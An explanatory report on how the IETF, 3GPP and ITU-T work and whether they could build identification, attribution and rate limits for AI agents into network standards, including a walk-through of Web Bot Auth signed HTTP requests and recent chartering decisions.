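# Telecommunications Standards Bodies and the Governance of AI Agents

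## How an agent's traffic crosses the network, and who writes the rules for it

Telecommunications standards bodies write the shared technical rules that let a phone from one maker, a mobile network from another and a web server on another continent exchange data. Three of them wrote most of the rules behind today's Internet and mobile networks: the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) and the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T).

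An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It does this by taking actions, such as calling online services or other agents, and most of these actions send traffic over a network. The network is therefore one place where society might govern agents, which raises the questions of whether the standards bodies could build controls on agents into network infrastructure and whether they should.

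The controls at issue are agent identification, traffic attribution and rate limits. Agent identification lets a service or network verify which agent, or whose agent, is making a request. Traffic attribution links an action on the network, often after the fact, to the party responsible for it. A rate limit caps how many requests or how much data one party may send in a given time. All three depend on what information is available at each part of the network, which is easiest to understand by following one request from end to end.

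### A hotel booking, step by step

A traveller tells an agent on her phone to book a room in Lisbon for two nights. Suppose the agent drives a browser on the phone itself, so that the booking request leaves from her handset. (It may also consult an AI model on a remote server to decide what to click, but that is a separate exchange.)

The request first crosses the radio link to a base station of her operator, the company that runs the mobile network. Her SIM holds a permanent subscriber identity. To stop eavesdroppers from tracking a phone, the network gives it temporary identities, which Ericsson, a maker of network equipment, describes as short-lived, random and unlinkable. But when the phone enters a new network, or the network loses the temporary identity, the phone has to send the permanent one, and in 2G, 3G and 4G it does so in plain text. The 5G standards let the phone encrypt the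 part that identifies the individual subscriber. Encryption normally covers the data on the radio link too, so a nearby eavesdropper can't read it but can tell that some phone is active and roughly how much it sends.

The base station connects to the operator's core network, which authenticates users and routes their packets to the Internet, as IEEE's *3gpp Standards* explains. The operator knows more about the user's identity than any other network operator on the route. It has checked the user's SIM and can link the connection to an account, to the cell the phone is in, and often to a name and a payment method. It also assigns the phone an IP address, the number other machines use to send replies.

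The operator knows far less about what she is doing. The browser and the hotel's server encrypt their exchange with a protocol called TLS, so the operator cannot read the contents of the packets its core network carries. It can see their destination address, size and timing. In most connections it can also read the name of the site, because the browser sends that name unencrypted while setting up the encryption. The IETF calls this perhaps the most sensitive information that the current version, TLS 1.3, leaves unencrypted, and in March 2026 it published an extension, Encrypted Client Hello, that hides it. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, 2025) notes that the domain may still be visible through unencrypted look-ups in the domain name system or through the server's IP address. But browsers can encrypt the look-ups as well, and many sites share an address with others. With all these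 protections in use, the operator may learn only that its subscriber exchanged some data with a large hosting company.

Nothing in this traffic marks the sender as an agent. A person and a piece of software filling in the hotel's form produce the same kind of packets. Timing might offer a hint, since software can click faster than people do, but that is a guess based on behaviour and falls well short of identification.

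On the public Internet, the routers between the operator and the hotel read the source and destination addresses and pass the packets on. Mobile operators commonly put many subscribers behind one public address, so an outsider can usually tell from the source address which operator a packet came from, but not which customer. Only the operator's records can link the packet to a customer.

The hotel's web server, or a company that handles the hotel's traffic, decrypts the HTTP request, the message in which a browser asks for a page or submits a form. The server receives the dates, the guest's name, the card number and any cookies from earlier visits, all of which encryption hid from the operator. It also receives the operator's public address and a line of text identifying the browser, which the sender can set to anything. It does not receive the subscriber identity that the operator had just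 checked.

So the operator knows whose connection it is but not what the request asks for. The hotel can read the request, but it relies on the sender to say what is making it. A control on agents has to be applied by one of these two parties or carry information between them.

### The same booking from a data centre

Many agents run remotely rather than on the phone. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, launched with a browser that ran on OpenAI's machines. In that arrangement, the traveller's phone sends an encrypted instruction to the agent provider, the company that runs the agent. Her mobile operator sees the connection to that provider but not the exchange with the hotel. The booking request travels from a data centre to the hotel over fixed lines, so it is not tied to a SIM and does not pass through a mobile core network.

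The hotel's server now receives the request from an address that belongs to a cloud company. Few human guests browse from a data centre, so the hotel can reasonably suspect software. But thousands of principals may share that address, and the hotel cannot use it to tell a traveller's agent from a price-scraping tool on the same cloud. Only the agent provider can connect the traveller to the booking. Identification through the mobile operator therefore suits agents on phones far better than agents in data centres, whereas a signature that the provider attaches to the HTTP request could work for both.

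### Three bodies and their documents

The IETF, founded in 1986, standardises the layers that move data between any two machines, over any wire or radio. In the hotel example, it wrote the rules for IP packets, TLS and HTTP. It publishes its rules as RFCs, originally short for "Requests for Comments". It has no members, so anyone may take part, and participants decide by rough consensus. The IETF says in its introduction that "in no way does the IETF control, or even patrol, the Internet". It also says there that it is not value-neutral and favours decentralised control and "edge-user empowerment". These values are in tension with a proposal to put checks on users' software inside the network.

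3GPP dates from 1998 and specifies whole mobile systems: the radio link, the core network and the services that run on them. Its technical specifications define the SIM check, the temporary identities and the 5G method for concealing the permanent identity. 3GPP issues these specifications in numbered Releases, each a package of features manufacturers can build against. Companies contribute the proposals, and seven standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America then turn the results into their own documents, as 5G-ACIA's *About 3GPP* describes. A company must belong to one of the seven to join 3GPP as an individual member.

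ITU-T is part of a United Nations agency, and both states and companies take part in it. It publishes documents called Recommendations. The ITU counts more than 6,000 in force, on subjects including optical transmission, tariffs, telephone service and security. ITU-T is harder to assign to a single layer because its work appears at both the bottom and near the top. In the hotel booking, it covers the optical systems that carry the packets between cities, and also the format of the certificate that the hotel's server uses to prove its identity, which comes from Recommendation X.509.

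None of these documents is a law. A standard describes how to build something so that it works with what others have built, and a company that ignores it risks making incompatible products rather than being fined. According to the ITU, its Recommendations become mandatory only when states adopt them in national law, but networks generally comply anyway because the Recommendations are of high quality and guarantee that networks can interconnect. Laws and standards often work together. A legislature can require operators to provide a function and leave the technical design to a standards body. A standards body can also design a function that no law requires, whose use then depends on whether anyone wants it.

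### Whether the venue is overlooked

Discussions of AI policy usually focus on other standards bodies. The international bodies ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI and have published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that use AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. These documents mostly cover how an organisation develops, tests and manages its systems, and do not specify what form an agent's request takes when it reaches a hotel's server.

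The word "overlooked" is fair in that sense, but engineers at the network bodies have noticed agents, even if much of the AI policy debate takes place elsewhere. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes a side meeting on agent standards in Montreal that drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. It also works through an example similar to the hotel booking, in which a diner's agent has to reserve a table through a restaurant service's agent. ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* reports that the ITU-T security group is developing standards for agents' digital identities.

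They have noticed partly because of the traffic. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that automated systems now send more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 as 57.5% of webpage requests. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* defines the measure as a share of requests for HTML pages, not of bytes, so streaming video barely affects it. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) extends the claim to all traffic "on the Internet". That goes further than its evidence, because the data are Cloudflare's own and, by the paper's count, only a little over 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network.

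Most automated traffic does not come from agents. It includes traffic from search crawlers, scrapers, attack tools and programs that collect text for training AI models. On the network of DataDome, a firm that detects bots, AI of every kind accounted for 1.7% of requests in June 2026. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a paper for the World Wide Web Consortium, reports this figure but warns that each vendor measures a different part of the traffic and that their numbers are not directly comparable.

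The growth of agent traffic is easier to establish than its level. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports data from HUMAN Security, another bot-detection firm. On the sites the firm protects, agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level. About 85% of those requests went to product and search pages, and 1.9% reached a checkout. Using an agent to look at hotels is becoming common, but having it complete the booking is still fairly rare.

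### The case in five premises

The argument for these bodies as a place to govern agents needs five things to be true together.

1. Agents must use networks. For anything that crosses from one organisation to another, like the hotel booking, this is close to certain. Le Hegaret notes that a year earlier many people expected agents to bypass the browser and call services through dedicated interfaces, yet every major AI platform now offers a browser or a way to work one. Dedicated interfaces would run over the Internet in any case. The exception is work that stays inside one company's machines. An agent that deletes its employer's files, or two agents that collude within one data centre, may send nothing through an operator or across the public Internet.

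2. Networks follow a few shared standards. This premise has the best support. The traveller's phone works in Lisbon and at home because both networks follow 3GPP specifications, and her browser can open any hotel's site because all of them use the same few IETF protocols. The IETF article argues that work done in a standards body usually reaches much further than work by a single vendor, and the history of the Internet bears that out.

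3. A control written into a standard would be deployed. Here the argument becomes doubtful, and 5G itself supplies a reason. The concealed subscriber identity is in the standards, but Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, explain that operators may choose whether to use it. An operator has to enable it both on the network and on its customers' SIMs, and must also select a real cipher, since the standard permits a "null" one that conceals nothing. Networks comply readily with a rule when breaking it would cut them off from other networks. A phone call or a web page works just as well without agent identification, so that pressure is missing, and something else (a law, a large customer, a website that turns away unidentified agents) would have to supply it.

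4. The control would bind the agents that matter. By volume this looks promising. HUMAN's October data attribute 89% of agent requests to Meta and OpenAI, and 59% to a single product, Meta's personal agent Muse, so the agreement of two companies would cover most of what HUMAN counts. But what HUMAN counts is a problem. Osmonbekov observes that detection systems catch traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature, and that agents imitating human behaviour routinely slip past. The figure therefore probably leaves out many of the agents whose owners would rather not identify them, and a fraudster's agent on a rented server can do harm with very few requests. The leaders also change quickly. Perplexity's browser Comet generated 47.6% of the agent traffic HUMAN saw in June and 3.6% in October, while Muse did not launch until September. A standard that takes years to write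 cannot rely on the companies that happen to dominate when the work begins.

5. The costs would be acceptable. An identifier that follows an agent from site to site can also follow its principal. The same bodies have spent years removing identifiers of that kind: NIST notes that 5G, unlike earlier generations, explicitly defines when a network must refresh a phone's temporary identity, and Encrypted Client Hello exists to show networks less. A control that needed operators to look inside traffic would undo some of that work, while one at the hotel's server would not. Errors carry a cost as well. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed between 7% and 15% of real traffic, and at that rate a rule against unidentified agents would turn away a good many human guests. There are institutional costs too, if a few companies steer the standard to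 their own advantage or if rival blocs adopt incompatible versions. How large these would be depends a great deal on which control a body adopts and where in the network it places it.

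## How the IETF, 3GPP and the ITU reach decisions

Before a standard could introduce controls on AI agents into the network, the IETF, 3GPP or the ITU would have to agree on its text. All three aim for consensus but define it differently. An IETF group has consensus when it has answered every objection, even if some objectors remain unpersuaded. A 3GPP group has consensus when no company maintains an objection, and if one does, the companies can vote. In the ITU-T, the rule depends on the subject, and a single government can block a text that has regulatory consequences.

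### From Internet-Draft to RFC

An IETF proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post and which expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Drafts look more official than they are. For example, *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (Yao and Liu, 2026) sets out a layered design for agent communication and carries a standard notice that describes Internet-Drafts as working documents of the IETF. The draft is a proposal from two people, one at China Mobile and one at Alibaba Cloud.

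A draft normally needs a working group to become a standard. If no existing group covers the subject, supporters ask for a "birds of a feather" session (BoF), which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. Some BoFs are held only to exchange information, and others to assess whether the IETF should form a group. If the assessment is favorable, the supporters negotiate a charter, a short text that defines what the group will write and what is outside its scope.

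The charter goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which is made up of area directors who each supervise part of the IETF's work. They ballot on whether the charter is ready for outside comment, and ballot again once the comments are in. Their options include "Yes", "No Objection" and "Block". A Block holds up the charter until the director who entered it lifts it.

Once it has a charter, the working group adopts a draft and revises it in public, mostly on a mailing list. When the chairs judge that the group agrees, they send the text to their area director, who opens a comment period of at least two weeks for the whole IETF. The steering group then ballots on the document. A director can block it by entering a "Discuss" and explaining the problem. The document then waits until the authors fix the problem or persuade the director to drop the objection. The steering group has a procedure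 for overriding a lone Discuss but rarely uses it. After the ballot, an editor publishes the text as an RFC.

Chairs usually judge consensus using RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, which Pete Resnick wrote in 2014. Resnick argues that unanswered objections matter more than the number of people in favour. A group has to address each objection, but it does not have to accommodate it. For example, if a participant warns that an agent identifier would let websites track people, the group has to change the design, show that the risk does not arise, or explain why the benefit justifies it. If she still objects after that, the chairs can declare rough consensus anyway.

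Resnick concludes that a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. There may even be rough consensus with five in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred have turned up just to be counted and offer no technical reason. This gives the chairs a lot of discretion. A participant who thinks the chairs have misjudged can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee that oversees the IETF's technical direction.

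### The agentproto session in Vienna

The IETF's attempt to form a group on agent communication took eight months to get from a side meeting to a session that could consider forming one. Supporters drafted a charter after the side meeting in Montreal in November 2025, and by January Raggett (2026) was describing it to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. In March the IETF held a BoF to survey the competing efforts. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* lists this BoF as "non-WG-forming", meaning that it could not lead directly to a working group. Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Communication Protocols*, requested a group-forming session on 17 May and had approval by 11 June. The session, called agentproto for short, met in Vienna on 23 July.

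The IETF had presented it as a way to decide which building blocks need a standard, after a year in which companies had produced many overlapping protocols. Two that came up repeatedly in Vienna were the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The Linux Foundation now hosts both. The proponents wanted a "session layer" between such protocols and the network's transport, to keep a long task going while agents and people join, pause or drop out. In their example, a business traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, and the cancellation has to reach the right agents at several companies.

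At the end the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that co-chair Orie Steele compiled with the help of an AI agent, give these counts:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
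| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Three quarters of those who took a side wanted a group with this charter, shortly after participants had rejected the charter's scope by more than three to one. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, said people should not confuse "is it correct" with "is it complete", but the discussion suggests a more fundamental disagreement. Ted Hardie wanted to rewrite the charter around passing context between parties that do not fully trust each other. Brian Trammell, who regarded agents as just programs communicating with each other, asked for the smallest set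 of functions that would make the new part work. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until others had a proof of concept. Mark Nottingham asked why a protocol should do something that the endpoints could manage themselves, and Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate MCP and A2A users to rebuild on a new IETF layer.

The last row is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to govern agents through standards, because a protocol has little effect on traffic if few companies implement it. Many people offered to write or review documents, but only 42 offered to implement them, and barely half as many people answered that question as answered the one on forming a group. This is weak evidence because the chairs added the question during the session and nobody knows how many of the 42 can commit their employers.

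The minutes label these counts "Not binding". The IETF has no members and so no electorate. Anyone present or online could raise a hand, so a company could win a binding vote by sending more staff. Farrell also remarked at the start of the session that not all the proponents were represented in the room. According to Resnick, a count cannot show whether the objections have answers. The chairs therefore take the results to the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can object, and the steering group decides on the charter.

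It is unclear whether agentproto had a charter by the time the IETF met again, in San Francisco on 14–20 November 2026. In early July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page still had the notice "Not chartered yet". On 22 October, the steering group approved a charter for a different group on agents. That charter listed agentproto among the working groups the new group would coordinate with. This suggests that the steering group expected agentproto to go ahead, but does not prove that it had been chartered.

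### DAWN: one objection, then a charter

DAWN (Discovery of Agents With Names) did get its charter. It covers a narrower subject, how a client learns that an agent exists and how to reach it. Its BoF on 21 July went no more smoothly than agentproto's. According to notes from the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla, the lead author of Encrypted Client Hello, complained that the group would solve the easy part and had no plan for anything difficult. Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole Internet unsolvable and wanted to exclude it. Usama Sardar thought it made little sense to leave trust out of scope when some of the agents a client discovers may be malicious.

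Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, insisted on a narrow scope and ended the session unsure whether a working group would form. He had said that if the discussion settled by September, the steering group could take up the charter in October and the working group could start in November, but that otherwise even March would be too early.

Two area directors blocked the charter for the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). Mohamed Boucadair had lifted his Block by 28 August, although he still wanted to know whether a search would always start from a name the client already had. Roman Danyliw entered another on 31 August. The ballot page shows that, on that date, the charter had enough support to go out for comment as soon as he lifted it.

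Danyliw's complaints were about vagueness, and the charter that the steering group approved on 22 October, also titled *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is different on the points he raised:

- The August draft covered discovery within a local network, within an organisation or between organisations, and Danyliw asked how the last of these differed from the whole Internet. The approved text limits it to cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship.
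- The draft told the group to "consider" confidentiality and integrity, and he asked whether that meant it could ignore them. The group must now protect the integrity of all discovery information. The new commitment does not mention confidentiality.
- He asked what the "minimum discovery information" was. Defining it is now one of the group's tasks, with an agent's type, its address and the protocol it uses among the examples.

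The Block therefore seems to have been mostly a demand for better drafting. The group still went from BoF to approved charter in 93 days.

The charter also includes little that would help to govern agents. During its first phase, DAWN may not work on searching or indexing agents across the wider Internet, on catalogues of what agents can do, or on any communication after discovery. It also may not work on "identity management of AI agents, tools, and skills" or on deciding which agents to trust, beyond securing its own exchanges. Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, welcomed an earlier version of these exclusions because it left identity and authorisation to others.

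Agentproto's chairs had made the same choice. In their slides, published by the IETF, they referred questions of identity to WIMSE, a working group on identities for programs that run in data centres and elsewhere, and questions of authorisation to OAuth, the group behind the common method for giving one service limited access to another. Eckel noted in August that WIMSE was adopting a draft on agent identity. Another group, Web Bot Auth, works on how automated clients can authenticate themselves to websites. The ballot on its charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), shows no Block.

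Dividing the work in this way gets charters approved, but it can leave a gap. At both Vienna sessions, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that the credentials WIMSE and OAuth deal with expire and identify a program only while it runs, whereas an audit is only worth building if it can later identify who was responsible for the agent. He asked which group would provide for a durable owner, but the minutes record no answer.

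### 3GPP: companies, stages and the calendar

In 3GPP, a company makes a proposal by submitting a written contribution to a working group, and the proposal has to fit a timetable. A new work item needs at least four supporting members, including the company itself, and approval from the plenary above the working group. The group often starts with a study, which compares the options in a non-binding report. It then does the "normative" work that produces the specification.

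3GPP's normative work has three stages. Stage 1 describes what a service must do from the user's point of view. Stage 2 defines the architecture, including which part of the network performs each function. Stage 3 specifies the messages in enough detail for two manufacturers to build equipment that works together. In each Release, every stage ends in a "freeze", after which the groups accept corrections but no new functions. 3GPP allows some exceptions, and it accepted one set of requirements for railway communications that had missed the Release 20 freeze in June 2025.

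3GPP is now deciding what 6G will contain, so its calendar matters for AI agents. *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026) describes the position as of April 2026; Jain, of Intel, chairs the plenary for services and system architecture. For 6G, Release 20 contains only studies. The requirements study finished in March 2026, with AI among the most heated topics. The architecture study should finish in March 2027, and the drafts under evaluation include one on coordinating AI agents. Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications. The chairs proposed freezing stage 1 in March 2027, stage 2 in June 2028 and stage 3 in December 2028, followed in March 2029 by the machine-readable definitions that manufacturers load into their software. They expected to settle these dates in June 2026.

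At each step the chair asks whether any company objects. If one does, the delegates usually look for wording that everyone can accept. If that fails, 3GPP's working procedures let the chair call a vote. Each member company has one vote, and a proposal needs at least 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. A single company therefore cannot block a proposal in an ordinary meeting, but a group with just under a third of the votes can. The agentproto count of 154 to 51 comes to 75%, which would have been enough to pass a proposal in a 3GPP vote. Votes on technical questions are rare, partly because companies will need each other's support on the next item.

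### The ITU-T: two routes and the role of states

The ITU-T works through study groups, each responsible for a field, and both states and companies submit texts to them. Study Group 13, which deals with future networks, met in Tashkent for ten days in late 2025. According to ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2025), the meeting had 363 delegates, two thirds of them online, and 297 contributions totalling 3,620 pages.

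Most finished technical texts go through the alternative approval process, one of the ITU's two approval routes. The study group "consents" to the text, and the ITU then opens a four-week Last Call in which states and companies can comment. If nobody raises a substantive problem, the text becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If someone does and the dispute returns to the study group, more than one state must object to stop approval. Twenty-two texts from Tashkent went into Last Call on 15 November 2025.

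The traditional approval process is for texts with policy or regulatory implications, and it gives member states the decision. The study group first "determines" that the text is mature, and the ITU's secretariat then asks member states whether the group may proceed to approve it. If at least 70% of the replies are favourable, the text goes to the group's next meeting, where it passes only if no member state present opposes it. Companies can argue their case but have no say in the final decision. Study Group 13 approved four Recommendations this way in Tashkent, including a framework for assessing how trustworthy a network is, and began the process for a fifth.

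Groups also drop proposals that nobody is working on. A draft on "decentralized trustworthy network infrastructure" had been on the alternative route, but nobody had offered a change to it since February 2023. The group closed the work in Tashkent after receiving two contributions that proposed doing so.

The ITU-T also sets up focus groups, which often attract attention because they take up new subjects early. They are open to people from outside the ITU's membership, and member states have not agreed to anything they write. A focus group cannot issue a standard and can only hand documents to its parent study group, which decides whether to begin its own work. For instance, the focus group on AI-native telecommunication networks asked Study Group 13 to open work items on two documents, one about its experiments and one about concepts and definitions. The study group opened a work item only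 for the second, as a technical report, which ranks below a Recommendation.

### A mandatory agent identifier in each body

Suppose someone proposes in December 2026 that every request from an AI agent must carry a verifiable identifier naming the company that runs it. The dates in the table are rough estimates that assume the proposal meets no unusual resistance.

| Body | Smallest opposition that can stop it | Last formal chance to do so | Plausible date of a standard |
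|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | One area director, while the objection stands | Steering-group ballot on the finished text | 2030 or 2031 |
| 3GPP | Companies with more than 29% of the votes cast | Approval of the stage 3 specifications | March 2029, or about December 2030 |
| ITU-T | One member state | Study-group meeting that approves the text | Late 2028 |

In the IETF, the proposal would face difficulties well before the final ballot. WIMSE or Web Bot Auth might take on an identifier, but a duty on all agents would probably need a new charter, which a single Block can hold up. The charter would have to define which software counts as an agent, and the Vienna session showed that this is hard. Several speakers there asked for a definition, and one regarded an agent as essentially a pattern of interaction. In the working group, the proposal's supporters would have to answer privacy objections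 from participants in an organisation that has already refused to design for wiretapping. The estimate in the table is based on the IETF's method for signing web requests, which was a working-group document for almost four years before its publication in February 2024. A contested proposal can take twice as long, and Encrypted Client Hello took nearly eight years from its first draft in 2018.

Making the identifier mandatory would also have less effect than it might seem. An RFC can require conforming software to send the identifier, but a request without one would still be valid HTTP, and existing servers would answer it. The version most likely to be approved is an optional identifier that websites can choose to require.

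A 3GPP proposal would need to be among the Release 21 requirements before they freeze in March 2027, which leaves about three months. Missing that deadline would delay the identifier until around December 2030, assuming Release 22 follows Release 21 by the same 21 months that separate both the requirements freezes and the final freezes of Releases 20 and 21. Opponents could act at the plenary that approves the work or at any of the three stages. They might not need to defeat the proposal, because they could accept the function but make its use optional for operators, as 3GPP did with the concealed subscriber identity in 5G. The resulting standard would cover only agents that connect through a mobile network.

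The ITU-T looks quickest. Its security group already works on digital identities for agents. Drafting a text might take a year or so, and approval might follow about eight months after determination, judging by the gap between Study Group 13's meetings in March and October 2025. But an identifier that every agent had to carry has obvious regulatory implications, so it would almost certainly go through the traditional approval process. Under that process, a single government can stop a text by opposing it at the last meeting. Even if the text were approved, it would bind nobody until states wrote it into law.

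These dates are far off for a market whose busiest agent in October 2026 had launched only the month before. In Vienna, Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. But companies do not have to wait for publication. Chrome and Firefox turned on Encrypted Client Hello in 2023, more than two years before it became an RFC, because their makers wanted it and could deploy it with willing websites. An agent identifier could spread the same way if the large agent providers and the sites their agents visit both wanted one, though providers that did not want one could ignore the draft.

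## Agent identification by signed requests

An identifier on a request is useful only if both sides agree on what it stands for. On the traveller's hotel booking, it could stand for the AI model that picks the room, the software product built around that model, the copy of the software working on her trip, the agent provider, or the traveller herself. A website can treat these as roughly the same thing while a single program does all the work, but the differences matter when the agent creates a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the task.

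Suppose the traveller's agent creates a subagent to compare rooms and runs it on a cheaper model from another company:

| What the identifier stands for | When the subagent takes over | What the hotel could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Changes | Restricting a model with a known flaw |
| Software product | May change | Setting one rule for all copies of a product |
| Running instance | Changes | Stopping one copy that misbehaves |
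| Agent provider | Stays the same, unless the subagent runs elsewhere | Sending complaints, or blocking the company |
| Principal | Stays the same | Charging for the room, or settling a dispute |

A service often can't tell a subagent from its parent. Karthik Rampalli said at a July 2026 meeting that subagents use the credentials of the agent that created them, so every request appears to come from the parent (IETF minutes). Agent providers create the same problem on a larger scale. According to an Internet-Draft on agent instances, posted to the IETF in July 2026, a provider typically registers one identifier and runs many agents under it at once. A service then can't block one misbehaving agent without blocking all of them.

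No single identifier suits every purpose. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that the reasons for identifying agents call for very different information, and that some may not require identification at all. A hotel that wants to send agents a plain price list only needs to know that the visitor is software. If an agent books the wrong week, deciding who pays requires knowing who the principal was and what she had asked for. But an identifier for the principal is also the most dangerous for privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is keeping from her employer. Services that could link the agent's requests to her would learn much more than which sites she visited.

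Agent identification, as a control, covers the name a sender gives and authentication, which proves that the name is genuine. The name alone identifies the sender only weakly, since anyone can type the name of a well-known agent into a request. Authorisation is the decision about what the sender may do, and it is largely independent of the other two. A hotel may be certain which company's agent is asking for a room without knowing whether the traveller agreed to spend €400. It can also honour a prepaid voucher without knowing who is presenting it.

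### How Web Bot Auth works

The IETF's main effort to give websites that proof is Web Bot Auth, a way for automated clients to sign their requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current design. As the hotel booking showed, neither the text a browser sends to identify itself nor the IP address can provide that proof. Shared passwords would work only if an agent arranged one with every site it might visit.

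A signature avoids these problems with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The provider uses the private key to sign, and anyone with the public key can check the result, but the public key cannot produce a signature. A booking would go as follows:

1. The agent provider generates the pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a "directory", a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
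2. When the agent is about to send a request, its software selects certain parts of the request, adds the time and an expiry time, and signs them all with the private key.
3. The software sends the request with three extra header fields, which are lines of information that come before the contents of the request.
4. The hotel's server reads the provider's domain from one of these fields and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
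5. The server checks the signature, using the public key and the parts of the request that it actually received. If someone has changed one of those parts on the way, or signed with some other key, the check fails.

The method for selecting and signing parts of a request is an existing IETF standard called HTTP Message Signatures. Web Bot Auth adds the directory and some rules about what to sign. A signed booking might look like this, with made-up domains, the key identifier and signature shortened, and the usual "https" prefix left off the provider's address:

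```
POST /book HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="agent-provider.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796428800; expires=1796428860;
    keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:RdNFx5Bj...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the domain where the hotel can find the key. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts: the method (`POST`, which submits a form), the hotel's domain, the path `/book` and the provider's address. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and the signature is valid for the minute between them. The server uses the `keyid`, a fingerprint of the public key, to find the right key in the directory. The last field is the signature.

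The signed parts do not include the guest's name, the dates or the card number, because these are in the body of the request, which Web Bot Auth doesn't require an agent to sign. A company that decrypts traffic on the hotel's behalf could therefore copy the three fields onto a different booking and send it within the same minute. An agent that signs only the minimum is even more exposed, because its signature would be valid for any request to that hotel until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before.

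The agent can extend its signature to the body of a request by adding a digest, a short code computed from the body's contents, and signing that as well. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic, such as that from search crawlers, only fetches pages. That is a poor reason to leave it optional for an agent that spends money.

### What the hotel learns from a valid signature

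A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the provider's address signed the listed parts of the request, but not that the company behind the address is honest or that the traveller authorised the booking. In the terms of the table above, the signature usually identifies the provider or one of its products. A provider that wants sites to tell two of its agents apart should give each its own keys and directory. The draft warns against tying a key to an individual person, because websites could use it to track that person.

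A subagent or a helper service can add a second signature. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent works through another company's remote browser. Both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The website can confirm that the browser passed on a request bearing the agent's signature, but it can't conclude that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other specifications.

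Servers that store keys, such as the hotel's, must look up a key by its fingerprint and the address in `Signature-Agent` together. If the hotel used the fingerprint alone, an attacker could publish a key on his own domain and make an ordinary visit so that the hotel saved it. He could then sign a request with the same key but put a well-known provider's address in `Signature-Agent`. The signature would be valid, and the hotel would attribute the request to the provider, which would have no way to notice.

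If a thief steals a private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its directory, but websites will accept the stolen key until they next refresh their copies of the directory. The sample directory in the draft allows them to keep a copy for a day. The provider has no faster way to revoke the key. A provider can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and start using a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

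### Deployment ahead of the standard

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the IETF had agreed on a standard. According to Rijo, Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme on 1 July, the same day it began testing a system that charges crawlers for access. The IETF's steering group approved a working group on 23 October. The announcement, IETF's *WG Action* (2025), set April 2026 as the date for sending the finished specifications to the steering group. The working group did not adopt its first document, the draft by Meunier and Major, until 1 September 2026. The draft's status page lists it as a working-group document with no steering-group review under way.

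By then the scheme had several large users. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as does the browser that Amazon offers to companies building agents. Visa and Mastercard have based their agent payment systems on the same scheme. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the scheme experimental and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Rijo doesn't list Meta, whose agent Muse sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted in October.

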